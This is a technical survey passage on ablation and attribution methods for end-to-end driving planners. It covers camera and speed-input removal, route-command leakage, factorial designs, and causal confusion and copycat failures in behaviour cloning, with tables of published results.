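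On the real frames, masking the flagged agents raised the average distance to the human path from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and the collision rate from 0 to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues take the small size of these changes as evidence that open-loop error can't detect spurious reliance. The changes are equally consistent with some of the masked agents having been useful. Stability rose slightly, from 0.887 to 0.896, but real frames have no known answers, so this figure comes from the version of the test that Guo and colleagues had shown to overstate the benefit of such repairs.

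The audit also clears SparseDrive's memory before every frame, so it measures a planner that can't use anything it saw a moment earlier.

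## Removing whole inputs: cameras, speed and route

To find out how much a model relies on its speed reading or its route command, researchers remove the whole input channel and measure how much worse the model plans. Covering part of an image can't reveal this. Researchers call two versions of this experiment "ablation". One blanks the channel in a trained model, and the other trains a new model without it. When the removed input is the car's speed, the two results can differ by several metres.

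### Blanking an input and retraining without it

Let E(θ, S) be the average error of a model with weights θ when it receives the inputs S. Training on all the inputs V gives the weights θ_V, and training without input i gives the weights θ_V∖i. The two experiments measure

blanking: E(θ_V, V∖i) − E(θ_V, V)

retraining: E(θ_V∖i, V∖i) − E(θ_V, V)

Blanking an input measures how much a trained model relies on it, which is useful to an engineer who worries that a speed sensor will fail on the road. An engineer deciding whether to give the planner a speed input at all would instead retrain the model without it, to measure how much the task requires that input given the other inputs, the data and the training method.

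Blanking an input and retraining without it can give very different results. When red lights and brake lights always coincide in the training data, a network may learn to brake for the brake lights alone. Blanking the brake lights then takes its braking from 1 to 0. A network retrained without them brakes for the red light instead and scores just as well on similar recordings, so the first network depends entirely on an input that the task doesn't need.

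*DriveWLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both experiments on one component of a planner. The component predicts internal features of the scene over the next four seconds, which the planner then uses. The full model scored 90.8 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that rates four-second plans out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort. Deleting the predicted features from the finished model lowered the score by 6.7 points to 84.1, while setting them to zero lowered it by 1.1 points to 89.7. A model trained without them scored 89.8, 1.0 point below the full model. Most of the 6.7-point drop probably comes from giving the network a shorter sequence than it had ever processed, rather than from losing the predictions.

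Retraining can also show that an input makes a model worse. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) studied planners that read maps and lists of road users instead of camera images, and tested them in closed loop on recorded city driving. They found that inputs describing the car's own motion made behaviour-cloned planners worse. They cite one such planner, Diffusion Planner, which loses nearly 10 points in closed loop when it receives extra inputs of this kind. The same kind of input helped their own planner, which learned by driving in a simulator with rewards for staying close to the human path. The effect of an input in retraining tests therefore depends on the training method as well as the task. The next section explains how cloning can make useful information about past motion harmful.

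### A planner that never sees the road

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) changed how researchers interpreted planning scores. It describes a very small neural network trained to plan without cameras, a laser scanner or a map. The network's only input is 21 numbers: four past positions with headings, the current velocity and acceleration, and a three-way route command. Two hidden layers of 512 units turn these into six future positions and headings.

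The table compares it with published planners on nuScenes. The errors are averages over horizons of one, two and three seconds.

| Planner | Inputs | Error (m) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Cameras, command | 1.03 | 0.31% |
| VAD | Cameras, command, ego status and history | 0.37 | 0.14% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Past positions | 0.97 | 0.49% |
| Zhai and colleagues | The same plus acceleration | 0.49 | 0.30% |
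| Zhai and colleagues | The same plus velocity | 0.35 | 0.23% |
| Zhai and colleagues | The same plus command | 0.29 | 0.19% |

Zhai and colleagues' model, which uses no camera input, had the lowest error of the models compared on nuScenes. VAD collided less often, but the difference of 0.05 percentage points amounts to two or three of the 4,819 test samples. The researchers call their model an "impractical toy" and present it as evidence about the benchmark. Since a planner can get the lowest error without cameras, a lower error on nuScenes doesn't prove that a model has better vision.

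The improvement in each row depends on which inputs the model already had. Adding acceleration reduced the error by 0.48 metres and adding velocity reduced it by only 0.14, but acceleration was added first, and four past positions already give a fair idea of velocity. Adding the inputs in another order could give different figures, a problem that Shapley values handle by averaging over all orders. The comparison with UniAD is also uneven, because that version had no ego status in its planning module.

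*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with those objections in mind. It dropped the past positions, partly because a human driver produced them, and kept only velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and the command. The error with these inputs was 0.35 metres. UniAD's error was 0.46 metres once its planning module received ego status, and VAD's stayed at 0.37.

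This is possible because most of the driving in nuScenes is straight (73.9% of the data, by Li and colleagues' count), so the car's motion over the next three seconds mostly continues that of the last second. Li and colleagues also tested a rule, with no learning, that continues straight ahead at the current speed. Its error was 0.83 metres, lower than that of UniAD (1.03) or VAD (1.25) when those models had cameras but no ego status.

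On a straight road, that rule goes wrong mainly when the car speeds up or slows down. If the car accelerates at a, it ends up ½at² away from the predicted position after t seconds, which is 4.5 metres after three seconds at 1 m/s². A network that receives the acceleration as an input can correct for much of this. A planner needs the cameras for events that haven't yet affected the car's motion, such as a pedestrian who is about to step out. If one sample in 100 contains such an event, and the planner without cameras misses the human path by an extra 10 metres there, its average error rises by only 0.1 metres.

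### Blank cameras and false speeds

A planner might use cameras even if the benchmark doesn't require them. To check, Li and colleagues altered one input at a time in the trained VAD model without changing its weights. The last column of the table shows how often planned paths run into the edge of the road, a measure they introduced.

| Input given to VAD | Error (m) | Collisions | Road-edge collisions |
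|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Images with artificial fog | 0.45 | 0.30% | 2.78% |
| Blank images | 0.46 | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Speed × 0.5 | 3.19 | 1.71% | 2.83% |
| Speed × 1.5 | 3.20 | 3.08% | 7.01% |
| Speed set to 0 | 6.16 | 7.98% | 1.23% |

With blank images, VAD's scores for detecting objects and mapping the road fell to zero, but its planning error rose by only 9 centimetres. Halving the speed reading raised the error by almost 3 metres.

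The speed rows do not in themselves show a fault, because a good planner has to start its path at the car's current speed and so should respond strongly to a false one. Given a speed of zero, as for a parked car, VAD planned to stay almost where it was. The errors are also close to proportional to the change in speed, since 3.08 is half of 6.16. When Li and colleagues set the speed to 100 m/s, the errors after one, two and three seconds were 113, 206 and 306 metres, roughly the distances a car would cover at that speed. The blank-image row is more worrying, because the error hardly changed when VAD had no visual information.

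The error rises much less when VAD is retrained without the same information. VAD had an error of 0.72 metres when trained without ego status in its planning module, and 1.25 metres when trained without it anywhere. Zeroing the speed in the finished model raises the error by 5.79 metres, while training without speed, acceleration and yaw from the start raises it by 0.88, so VAD depends on its speed input far more than it needs to.

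The size of the effect also depends on where the speed enters the network. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, tested a version of VAD in which ego status enters through the internal bird's-eye map of the scene. Setting the speed to zero gave an error of 5.54 metres, close to Li and colleagues' figure. But setting it to 100 m/s gave an error of 14.93 metres, compared with 208 metres in the model that feeds speed straight to its planning module. They then built a planner with two branches, one of which makes its internal map without ego status, and a module that combines the two. Its error with zero speed was 4.08 metres, so it relied less on the speed input, but still heavily.

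### The choice of score can hide the cameras

Even for VAD, how much the cameras appear to matter depends on the metric. Blanking them raised the distance error by about a quarter, road-edge collisions by half and ordinary collisions by nearly two thirds, although the last figure is based on few cases. Setting the speed input to zero made the distance error more than 16 times as large but halved the rate of road-edge collisions, because the model then planned to stay in place, which rarely takes the car over the road edge.

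The contrast is sharper in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, which tested Impromptu-VLA, a VLA with 3 billion parameters. The model receives one front image and a text prompt with its ego status and three seconds of history. The study degraded the images in several ways without retraining the model. Downsampling shrinks an image and enlarges it again, which removes detail. Pruning discards some of the image tokens.

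The open-loop scores come from nuScenes, and the closed-loop scores come from NeuroNCAP, a simulator of dangerous situations, such as a stationary car in the vehicle's path.

| Change to the image | Open-loop error | Closed-loop safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.311 m | 1.555 |
| Downsampled by 50% | +1.6% | −5.3% |
| Downsampled by 75% | +2.3% | −27.2% |
| Downsampled by 90% | +2.6% | −31.5% |
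| 90% of tokens pruned, least important first | +5.8% | −6.4% |
| Image removed | +7.1% | −14.6% |
| Large blocks of tokens shuffled | +4.5% | +8.0% |

None of the downsampling or pruning changed the open-loop error by more than 5.8%, which is less than 2 centimetres. But the downsampling that raised open-loop error by 2.3% reduced the closed-loop safety score by more than a quarter.

The smaller closed-loop changes are less reliable. Even with intact inputs, the model collided in 76.6% of scenarios, and one kind of shuffling improved its score. The paper suggests that shuffling made the car more cautious. Removing the image did less harm than downsampling it by 75%, perhaps because a poor image can mislead a model that would otherwise rely on its history. The decline under downsampling is more convincing because it grows with the amount of downsampling.

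The two columns also use different scenes. The staged scenes contain obstacles that past motion can't predict, and most nuScenes recordings don't, so the scenes alone may explain part of the contrast. Other results support this. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five planners on simulated traffic with a broader range of driving behaviour than nuScenes, and Zhai and colleagues' network had the highest open-loop error as well as the worst closed-loop driving. An open-loop test can therefore show the weakness of a planner without cameras if the driving is varied enough.

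The other result comes from NAVSIM, where the planner commits to one four-second plan and the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, replaced every camera image with uniform grey. Across the models they tested, the loss ranged from 18.6 to 49.6 points out of 100. Their own best model fell from 91.27 to 52.97. The NAVSIM score is

100 × N × D × (5P + 5T + 2C) / 12

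where N drops if the plan causes a collision, D drops to zero if it leaves the drivable area, and P, T and C measure progress, time to collision and comfort. A plan that drifts half a metre over the kerb adds little to a distance error, but it loses all its points here.

The measured effect of speed also depends on the score used. In Tang and colleagues' open-loop test, multiplying VAD's speed input by 0.5 and by 1.5 gave nearly equal errors, 3.05 and 3.22 metres. In closed loop on Bench2Drive, the lower speed reading reduced the driving score only from 44.35 to 41.22, while the higher one reduced it to 22.78. A distance error is the same whether a plan is too short or too long by a given amount, though driving too far is usually more dangerous.

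The claim that the two-branch planner is more resilient also has weaker support in closed-loop driving. When the speed input was set to zero, the planner's driving score fell by 29.56 points and VAD's fell by 29.72. The planner still drove better than VAD when given a false speed, but mainly because it started with a higher score.

### Route commands that contain the answer

In recorded driving data, including Waymo's, the route command is often derived from the car's later movement, which makes the effect of removing it harder to interpret. Zhai and colleagues followed common practice on nuScenes and set the command to "left" if the car moves more than 2 metres to the left within the next three seconds, with "right" defined in the same way. Adding the command reduced their error from 0.35 to 0.29 metres, but some of that gain may come from information about the car's future movement that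 a navigation system could not supply.

A more detailed route input can leak more about the recorded drive. *AutoE2E* draws the route as a corridor of lanes with a marker at the destination. For its main test data, software fits the corridor to the path the car drove, and the marker is where the recording ends. *AutoE2E* acknowledges that this test alone can't show that the route input caused any gain in accuracy, and that isolating its effect would take an experiment on the same scenes.

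One such experiment would keep a junction scene fixed and change only the command. There is no human path for the turn the driver didn't take, so the distance error can't be used. The investigator can instead check whether the plan turns in the commanded direction and stays on the road.

Average scores can hide the importance of the route, just as they can for the cameras. Fu and colleagues retrained a planner without the route command, and its NAVSIM score fell by 0.20 points, a difference that chance could explain. Retraining without ego status lowered the score by 0.63 points, which chance was unlikely to explain. They trained each version three times and compared the versions on the same scenes, and differences this small would mean little without those steps. But most stretches of road have only one sensible way to go, so a planner could depend completely on the command at forks and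 still lose almost nothing on average without it. The ablation is therefore more informative when tested only at junctions.

### Removing two inputs at once

Removing an input channel doesn't always remove its information. *VLG-Drive* (2026) gives its planner past motion both as a line of text and through earlier camera frames. It retrained the planner without the text to test another part of the design, and notes that the planner could still get motion information from the frames. A small drop in performance from such an ablation would not mean that past motion is unimportant.

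A factorial design deals with this by testing every combination of inputs. With two inputs there are four cells. Let s₁₁ be the score with both inputs, s₁₀ the score with only the first, s₀₁ the score with only the second, and s₀₀ the score with neither. The interaction is

I = s₁₁ − s₁₀ − s₀₁ + s₀₀

and the loss from removing both inputs is

s₁₁ − s₀₀ = (s₁₁ − s₀₁) + (s₁₁ − s₁₀) − I

The two brackets are the losses from removing each input alone, so they add up to the joint loss only if I is zero.

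For the braking rule min(1, r + l), the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. For the averaging rule (r + l)/2 it is 0, and for the product rule r × l it is +1. The interaction therefore distinguishes the three cars, which had identical Shapley values. A negative interaction means that the inputs can substitute for each other, and a positive one means that the model depends on having both.

Li and colleagues' retrained models fill three of the four cells for cameras and ego status. Their simple camera planner had an error of 0.35 metres with both inputs and 0.55 with cameras alone. Their network without cameras also had an error of 0.35. Removing the cameras thus costs nothing and removing ego status costs 0.20 metres, which might suggest that removing both would cost 0.20. But a model with neither input would have to plan much the same path for a parked car as for one in fast traffic, and it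 would surely be wrong by metres. Either input can supply most of what the other does, so single removals make both look dispensable. (The network without cameras also has a different architecture, so these cells are not a strict factorial experiment.)

Fu and colleagues tested all four combinations of two training choices, rather than of two inputs. They trained a planner further on either clean images or a mixture of clean, blurred and darkened ones, and either froze its vision-language model or let it adapt. The table shows how many points each version then lost on NAVSIM under stronger blur and darkness.

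| | Clean images in extra training | Damaged images included |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model frozen | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| Vision-language model adapted | 2.27 | 1.31 |

Adapting the vision-language model made the planner more fragile by about a third of a point when the extra training images were clean, but less fragile by about two thirds of a point when some were damaged. The difference between these effects, the interaction, is −0.99 points (95% interval −1.24 to −0.75). Training on damaged images had no apparent effect when the model was frozen, so testing either change alone would have missed the benefit of combining them.

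Some interactions come from how the score is calculated, not from the model. Suppose removing the cameras halves the D term in the NAVSIM score, removing the speed halves the final bracket, and neither removal affects the other's term. Starting from 100, removing either input alone lowers the score by 50 points, but removing both lowers it by only 75, because the two terms are multiplied. The interaction is +25, although the two faults are independent. It disappears if the investigator compares logarithms of the scores or reports each term separately.

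The number of cells in the design doubles with every input. Four inputs need 16 evaluations of a trained model, which takes little compute in open loop. Retraining needs 16 models, or 48 with three training runs of each. A reasonable compromise is to run the full design by blanking inputs, then retrain only for the pairs with a large interaction.

### Whether a blank image is a fair test

Cameras on a working car never produce a uniformly grey image, so a model that wasn't trained on one may respond in ways unrelated to how it normally uses its cameras. This objection applies mostly to large effects, which either the missing information or the unfamiliar image could have caused. VAD's plan hardly changed even though the blank image was just as unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity can't explain that result. The 38 points that Fu and colleagues' best model lost with grey images are therefore harder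 to interpret than VAD's 9 centimetres. Retraining that model without cameras would show how much of the loss is unavoidable.

A less artificial test is to swap in a real frame from another drive. Each image is then ordinary, but the combination may not be, as when a view of a car park is paired with a history of motorway driving. Choosing a replacement from a moment with the same speed and command avoids the worst mismatches. The test then examines what the cameras contribute beyond speed and command, which is often what the investigator wants to know. However, a swapped frame gives the model false information, just as a false speed does, so the change in the plan measures the response to a different scene rather than to a missing one.

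Another approach is to degrade the images gradually. When Fu and colleagues blurred the input of ReCogDrive-8B, a driving VLA, with radii of 2, 4 and 6 pixels, its score fell by 0.25, 1.67 and 4.41 points. A loss that begins with mild blur and grows steadily is hard to attribute to one unusual image. A small loss is ambiguous, though, because the model may cope well with blur or may barely use the cameras. Comparing it with the loss under grey images helps tell these apart. Fu and colleagues' best model, which had trained on blurred images, lost only 1.34 points at a radius of 6 but 38.3 with grey images, so it was still using its cameras. The most blur-tolerant models don't all pass this check. NoRD, a VLA that learned by imitation alone, lost 0.3 points on average under motion blur, compression and noise, but it also lost the least under grey images, 18.6 points, from a much lower starting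 score of 76.57.

Counterfactual pairs, like the simulated scenes with and without a stationary obstacle that Cercola and colleagues built, avoid blank and damaged images. They test one fact at a time rather than the whole channel, which is often an advantage. A planner's score may drop 38 points with grey images because it needs the cameras to stay on the road, but the planner may still drive into a stopped car that is visible in intact images.

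## Why history misleads: policies that copy the past

Giving a behaviour-cloned policy more information can make it drive worse. This happens most often with information about the car's own recent past. A driver's next action nearly always resembles the last one, so a policy can score well on recordings by continuing whatever the car was doing, then fail when it needs to change speed or direction.

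### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two identical networks trained on the same drives. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training loss, but the first learns to brake when the indicator is on, while the second has to learn to brake for what is on the road, such as a pedestrian. When the first network drives, the indicator comes on only after it brakes, so nothing makes it start braking.

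This is causal confusion, in which the policy treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause. A faithful saliency map of the first network would highlight the indicator, and masking the indicator would raise the network's error on recordings. Both results would be correct, but an engineer would be wrong to conclude from them that the indicator is a useful input.

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of policies for five simple control tasks and games. In Pong, for example, a small number on the screen showed the last move. Policies with this extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match those without it or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted held-out expert moves better but played worse.

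They also reproduce results from an earlier study that used the video game GTA V to compare driving policies with and without the car's past positions as input.

| Policy | Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

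The spreads are wide, so the collision counts alone would be weak evidence. But the policy that did worse on recordings did better on all three driving measures.

### Repeating the last action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) traces many such failures to the copycat problem, in which the policy works out the expert's previous action and repeats it. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light, then pulls away, and the recorder stores ten actions a second. Repeating the last action gives about 300 correct predictions and one wrong one, but a car that follows this rule never leaves the light.

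Copying past actions requires only that successive actions are strongly correlated and that the input history reveals the earlier ones. Two consecutive camera frames can reveal enough, so a policy may still copy after the speed input is removed.

Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated robot tasks by training a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. In Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. This suggests copying but doesn't prove it, because a network trained to predict an average action may act more smoothly than its expert even if it copies nothing. Some failures were easier to interpret, such as a simulated walker that fell because it kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and some simulated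 cheetahs that never started to move.

Discarding the history would have been a poor remedy, because history still helped in five of the six tasks. A single observation didn't show how fast the robot was moving. The cheetah's average reward rose from −38 to 820 with history, and to 1,250 when the researchers also suppressed copying.

### A stopped car that stays stopped

The best-known form of copying in driving is the inertia problem. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes it in a policy that sees one image and the car's current speed. In the training data, a stationary car almost always stays stationary for the next moment, so the policy learns to associate low speed with no acceleration. As a result, it stops too often and has trouble starting again.

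Researchers trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving and counted the episodes that failed after the car had stood still for at least eight seconds without trying to accelerate. The share of such failures rose with the amount of data, probably because each extra hour adds many frames of waiting and only a few of pulling away.

One remedy was to make the image-processing part of the network predict the car's speed as well. This pushes it to pick up visual cues such as free space and traffic lights, so the policy depends less on the speed input. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. It rose only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

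The random seed also affected how the policies drove. Two policies were trained on the same data with the same settings, but one hit other vehicles more often and the other kept stopping without a hazard. An attribution for one trained policy may therefore not hold for another trained the same way.

### When relying on history is the right answer

High attribution to history is common in current models. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), for instance, reports that vision and ego history dominate the trajectories of two driving VLAs. But a large weight on the past doesn't prove that a model is defective, as a small example shows.

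Let the expert's action aₜ have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.95 between one step and the next. The camera supplies cₜ, the right action plus independent noise with variance 0.25. A linear policy predicts the action as w·cₜ + h·aₜ₋₁, and least squares picks the weights that solve

1.25w + 0.95h = 1

0.95w + h = 0.95

The 1.25 is the variance of the camera signal, and each 0.95 comes from the correlation between successive actions. The solution is w ≈ 0.28 and h ≈ 0.68.

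| Inputs | Weight on camera | Weight on last action | Mean squared error on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.80 | – | 0.200 |
| Last action only | – | 0.95 | 0.098 |
| Both | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.070 |

The policy with both inputs gives the last action more than twice the weight of the camera, because the last action is a more precise clue than the noisy camera. No linear policy with these inputs can do better on recordings. The table also shows that recordings can mislead, since a policy that can't see the road has less than half the error of one that sees only the road. The ego-status results on nuScenes follow the same pattern.

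When the policy drives, the last action is its own rather than the expert's. If its last output was 0 and the car now needs to brake, the camera signal jumps to 1 and stays there. Each new output is 0.28 plus 0.68 times the previous output, which gives 0.28, 0.47, 0.60, 0.69, 0.75 and 0.80 for the first six steps. The output levels off at 0.28 / (1 − 0.68), or 0.89 with unrounded weights. The camera's full effect is about three times its one-step weight, because each response to the camera becomes part of the history input at the next step.

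The delay can still be dangerous. The camera-only policy reaches 0.80 at once, while the policy with history takes five more steps. At ten steps a second, that is half a second, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres. But the policy with history filters out more of the camera's noise, which adds a variance of 0.037 to its output, compared with 0.16 for the camera-only policy. Whether less noise is worth the delay depends on how quickly hazards appear, which can't be determined from the weights.

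The one-step weight also depends on the frame rate. Sampling the same driver's actions five times as often raises the correlation between neighbouring actions to about 0.99, assuming the correlation fades at a steady rate. With the same noise in each frame, the best camera weight drops to about 0.08. The output still levels off at 0.89 and passes 0.80 after about 26 of the shorter steps, slightly sooner in seconds than before. An engineer comparing one-step attributions would conclude that the model with the higher frame rate barely uses its camera, although it responds at least as quickly.

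The policy that uses only the last action is the worrying one because, starting from 0, it outputs 0.95 × 0 = 0 forever, whatever the camera shows. Letting a policy run after a sudden change in the scene distinguishes this case from the harmless one.

*AutoE2E* reports what looks like a real case. In its first closed-loop trial, an early version of the planner completed five simulated scenes without a collision but left the road in four of them, 2.5 to 4.1 seconds after taking control. The developers replayed the drives with the yaw-rate history (how fast the car had been turning) set to zero. The plan then stayed within about 2° of straight, even where the car had drifted 5° to 10° off its lane in the live run. They concluded that the planner was copying its own turns.

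The replay shows that the drift depended on the yaw-rate history. But a car driving straight also has a yaw rate of zero, so a model that only copies its past motion would plan a straight path too. The replay therefore can't show whether the model would have used the camera images to steer back into its lane. The developers plan to test this directly in a closed-loop run with the yaw-rate history set to zero.

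### Hiding the past, or part of it

The simplest remedy is to hide the history at random during training, so that the network must sometimes drive without it. According to *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025), *ChauffeurNet* (2018), an early imitation planner, hid past positions in half of its training examples. *ChauffeurNet* also switched off the imitation loss for random examples, leaving only penalties such as those for collisions and leaving the road. The model drove better with this method than when the imitation loss was given a smaller constant weight.

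De Haan and colleagues hide inputs more systematically. They divide the observation into separate factors and train one network under random masks that each remove some of them. The network also receives the mask, which identifies the missing factors. They then run the policy under different masks, record the rewards, and fit a linear model to find which factors to keep. This amounts to an ablation study scored in closed loop, on a network whose training data already included missing inputs.

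In the two simplest tasks, the search found the true causes within tens of episodes. In Pong, it learned to ignore the number showing the last move. But the method has to try out bad policies, which is acceptable in a game but not on a public road, and the researchers didn't test it on driving. Another version asks an expert to label selected situations instead of relying on rewards, but it didn't work on the Atari games.

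Wen and colleagues' method requires only recordings. Their policy has an encoder, which compresses the history into features, and a decoder, which turns the features into an action. They train a third network, the adversary, to predict the previous action from the features, and they train the encoder to make that prediction fail. The previous and next actions are so similar that removing everything about the previous one would also remove much of what predicts the next. The adversary therefore also receives the next action as input, so the encoder can't make it less accurate by removing information the two actions share.

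In Hopper, this adversary alone raised the error in predicting the expert's next action from 0.0009 to 0.0095, yet it more than doubled the reward, from 293 to 683. A developer who chose between the two policies by their error on recordings would have picked the worse one. But the researchers acknowledge that the gains with camera images were not yet significant.

*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for image inputs. One network takes the current frame and six earlier ones and learns to predict the change in action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁. Copying the last action doesn't help with this task, because it always means predicting a change of zero. A second network combines features from the first with the current frame to predict the action itself. Training the second network doesn't alter the first,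 so it can't push the first to extract the previous action from the history as a shortcut.

They compared the remedies in the CARLA simulator, with the speed input removed. The table shows successful episodes in dense traffic, averaged over three training runs. Keyframe weighting gives extra weight to moments when the expert's action changes unexpectedly. In DAgger, the policy drives, the expert supplies the action to take in the situations it reaches, and the policy is trained on those actions.

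| Method | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 13.1 | 2.0 |
| With history, no remedy | 34.1 | 15.3 |
| History hidden at random | 35.6 | 11.3 |
| Adversary | 31.2 | 8.3 |
| Keyframe weighting | 41.9 | 16.3 |
| DAgger | 42.7 | 12.0 |
| Residual action prediction | 52.0 | 25.7 |

History helped a great deal here, partly because the policy had no other way to judge its speed. Randomly hiding the history and using an adversary did little to improve driving from images.

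Chuang and colleagues also tested for copying directly. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy's output was to keep going, then replaced every earlier frame with a copy of the current one. The scene ahead stayed the same, but the car now appeared to have been standing still. The policy without a remedy switched to stopping in 40.88% of cases, compared with 22.96% for keyframe weighting and 16.18% for residual prediction. Identical frames, unlike a grey image, can occur when a car is waiting, so this ablation is fairer than most. However, it detects only false stops. Detecting a policy that keeps accelerating towards a pedestrian requires the opposite test, with a moving history and a new hazard in the current frame.

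The method improves the policy, but the reason is less certain. When the researchers trained the first network to predict the previous action instead of the change, the policy still succeeded in 47.0 episodes in the training town. This version kept 13 of the 18 episodes that the full method gained over the policy without a remedy, even though its features were trained to contain exactly the information the method is supposed to remove. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the two networks separate.

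### The same past with a new destination

A policy can do well on recorded driving by copying the past, because the future in a recording usually follows from it. Zhou and colleagues built a closed-loop benchmark to break this link. They took 3,888 scenes from Waymo's motion dataset, which describes traffic as tracks and maps rather than images, and kept the first second of each. They then searched along the lanes for other places the car could have gone by turning, changing lane or continuing straight. This produced about 9,096 scene-goal pairs.

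MTR, a motion predictor trained by imitation, was tested as a planner. An episode counted as complete if the car came within 2 metres of the goal.

| Planner and goals | Completed | Collided | Left the road | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR, original goals | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| MTR, expanded goals | 20.6% | 13.8% | 4.3% | 61.3% |
| MTR, expanded goals, path nearest the goal | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
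| MTR with reinforcement learning, expanded goals | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

The fall from 51.0% to 20.6% is weak evidence of copying, because MTR doesn't receive the goal as an input. The paper's description suggests that the expanded set still contains the original goals. If so, a planner that reached those at the old rate and never reached a new one would score 51.0% × 3,888 / 9,096, or 21.8%. The observed figure is close to that, so the fall mostly reflects the missing goal input.

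Choosing whichever of MTR's six candidate paths ends nearest the goal is a fairer test, but that version still failed in more than two thirds of cases. The low score could mean that none of the six paths led to the goal, for whatever reason. It would be cleaner to train an imitation planner with the goal as an input, then change the goal while keeping the history fixed.

The combined planner does receive the goal, and it also learns from rewards for progress and safety. It completed far more episodes but collided or left the road in 49% of them, twice as often as the imitation planner that chose the nearest path. Reinforcement learning mostly kept cars from getting stuck, but some of those cars then drove unsafely.

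### Predictors that hardly use their neighbours

Models that predict where other road users will go can also rely on the past. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, used Shapley values to measure how much each input helps such a model. They divided the model's prediction error, rather than its output, among the inputs. They removed a neighbour by cutting its connection to the target inside the model, and removed the target's own past by replacing it with the track of someone standing still. In each scene they kept the score of the most helpful neighbour, then averaged these scores over the dataset.

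On two pedestrian and campus datasets and on nuScenes, the target's own past accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Neighbours scored close to zero, about the same as a random person added to the scene. Removing all neighbours from the predictor Trajectron++ did not change its average error on nuScenes, which stayed at 0.49.

The same model did use neighbours when it trained on basketball games, where players constantly react to one another. Removing neighbours from the input raised its average error on those games from 4.86 to 6.62. The architecture can therefore learn interactions, but the ordinary traffic and pedestrian data provided little training signal for them.

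Makansi and colleagues conclude that the models don't use interactions on the common datasets, but their measurement doesn't quite support this. A neighbour that improves the prediction as often as it worsens it gets a score near zero, even though the model reacts to it. A dataset average can also hide a few moments when a neighbour matters a lot.

In the later deletion tests on SparseDrive and PlanT 2.0, described above, removing certain road users changed the plan. Both models are planners rather than predictors of other people's movements, so these tests don't overturn the 2021 result, but they show that a model can rely on the past and still respond to others. Zhou and colleagues note that Waymo researchers have since built a benchmark that tests motion predictors by removing road users from scenes.

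### Confusion, or a shift in what the model sees

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute that causal confusion is the right diagnosis. They point out that in the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, the policy can observe everything that influences the expert, including the previous action. Ordinary cloning would then recover the expert's rule, given enough varied data and a flexible enough network. They instead blame covariate shift, which arises because the policy trains on situations created by the expert's actions but drives in situations created by its own. If the policy brakes once by mistake, that action enters its input history, makes more braking likely, and takes the car further from anything in the training data.

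In their analysis, if a policy errs with probability ε at each step, its total number of errors over T steps can grow as T²ε in the worst case, instead of Tε. With one error per thousand steps and a drive of 100 steps, the bound is 10 errors rather than 0.1. They argue that a simulator is enough to correct the shift if the expert's data cover every situation the policy will reach. Otherwise, an expert has to label the new situations, as in DAgger.

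They concede that a hidden cause would change the argument, because cloning would then fail even with unlimited data. In the braking example with the noisy camera, the hidden cause is the true situation, which determines both the expert's last action and the next but reaches the policy only through noise. Even with unlimited data, the weights stay at 0.28 and 0.68. With a perfect camera, they would become 1 and 0, and the problem would disappear. Real cameras miss many things that a driver knows or can see, so the hidden-cause case seems more realistic. Codevilla and colleagues also found that more data made cars get stuck more often, which is evidence against a simple shortage of data as the explanation, although a lack of variety in the data could also explain it.

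How to interpret an attribution to the last action depends on which explanation is right. If the problem is causal confusion, any weight on that action is suspect, because it didn't cause the expert's next one. The weight does harm under distribution shift only once the policy's own actions replace the expert's. The noisy-camera example favours distribution shift, because the same weight of 0.68 gives the best predictions on recordings and causes the delay on the road.

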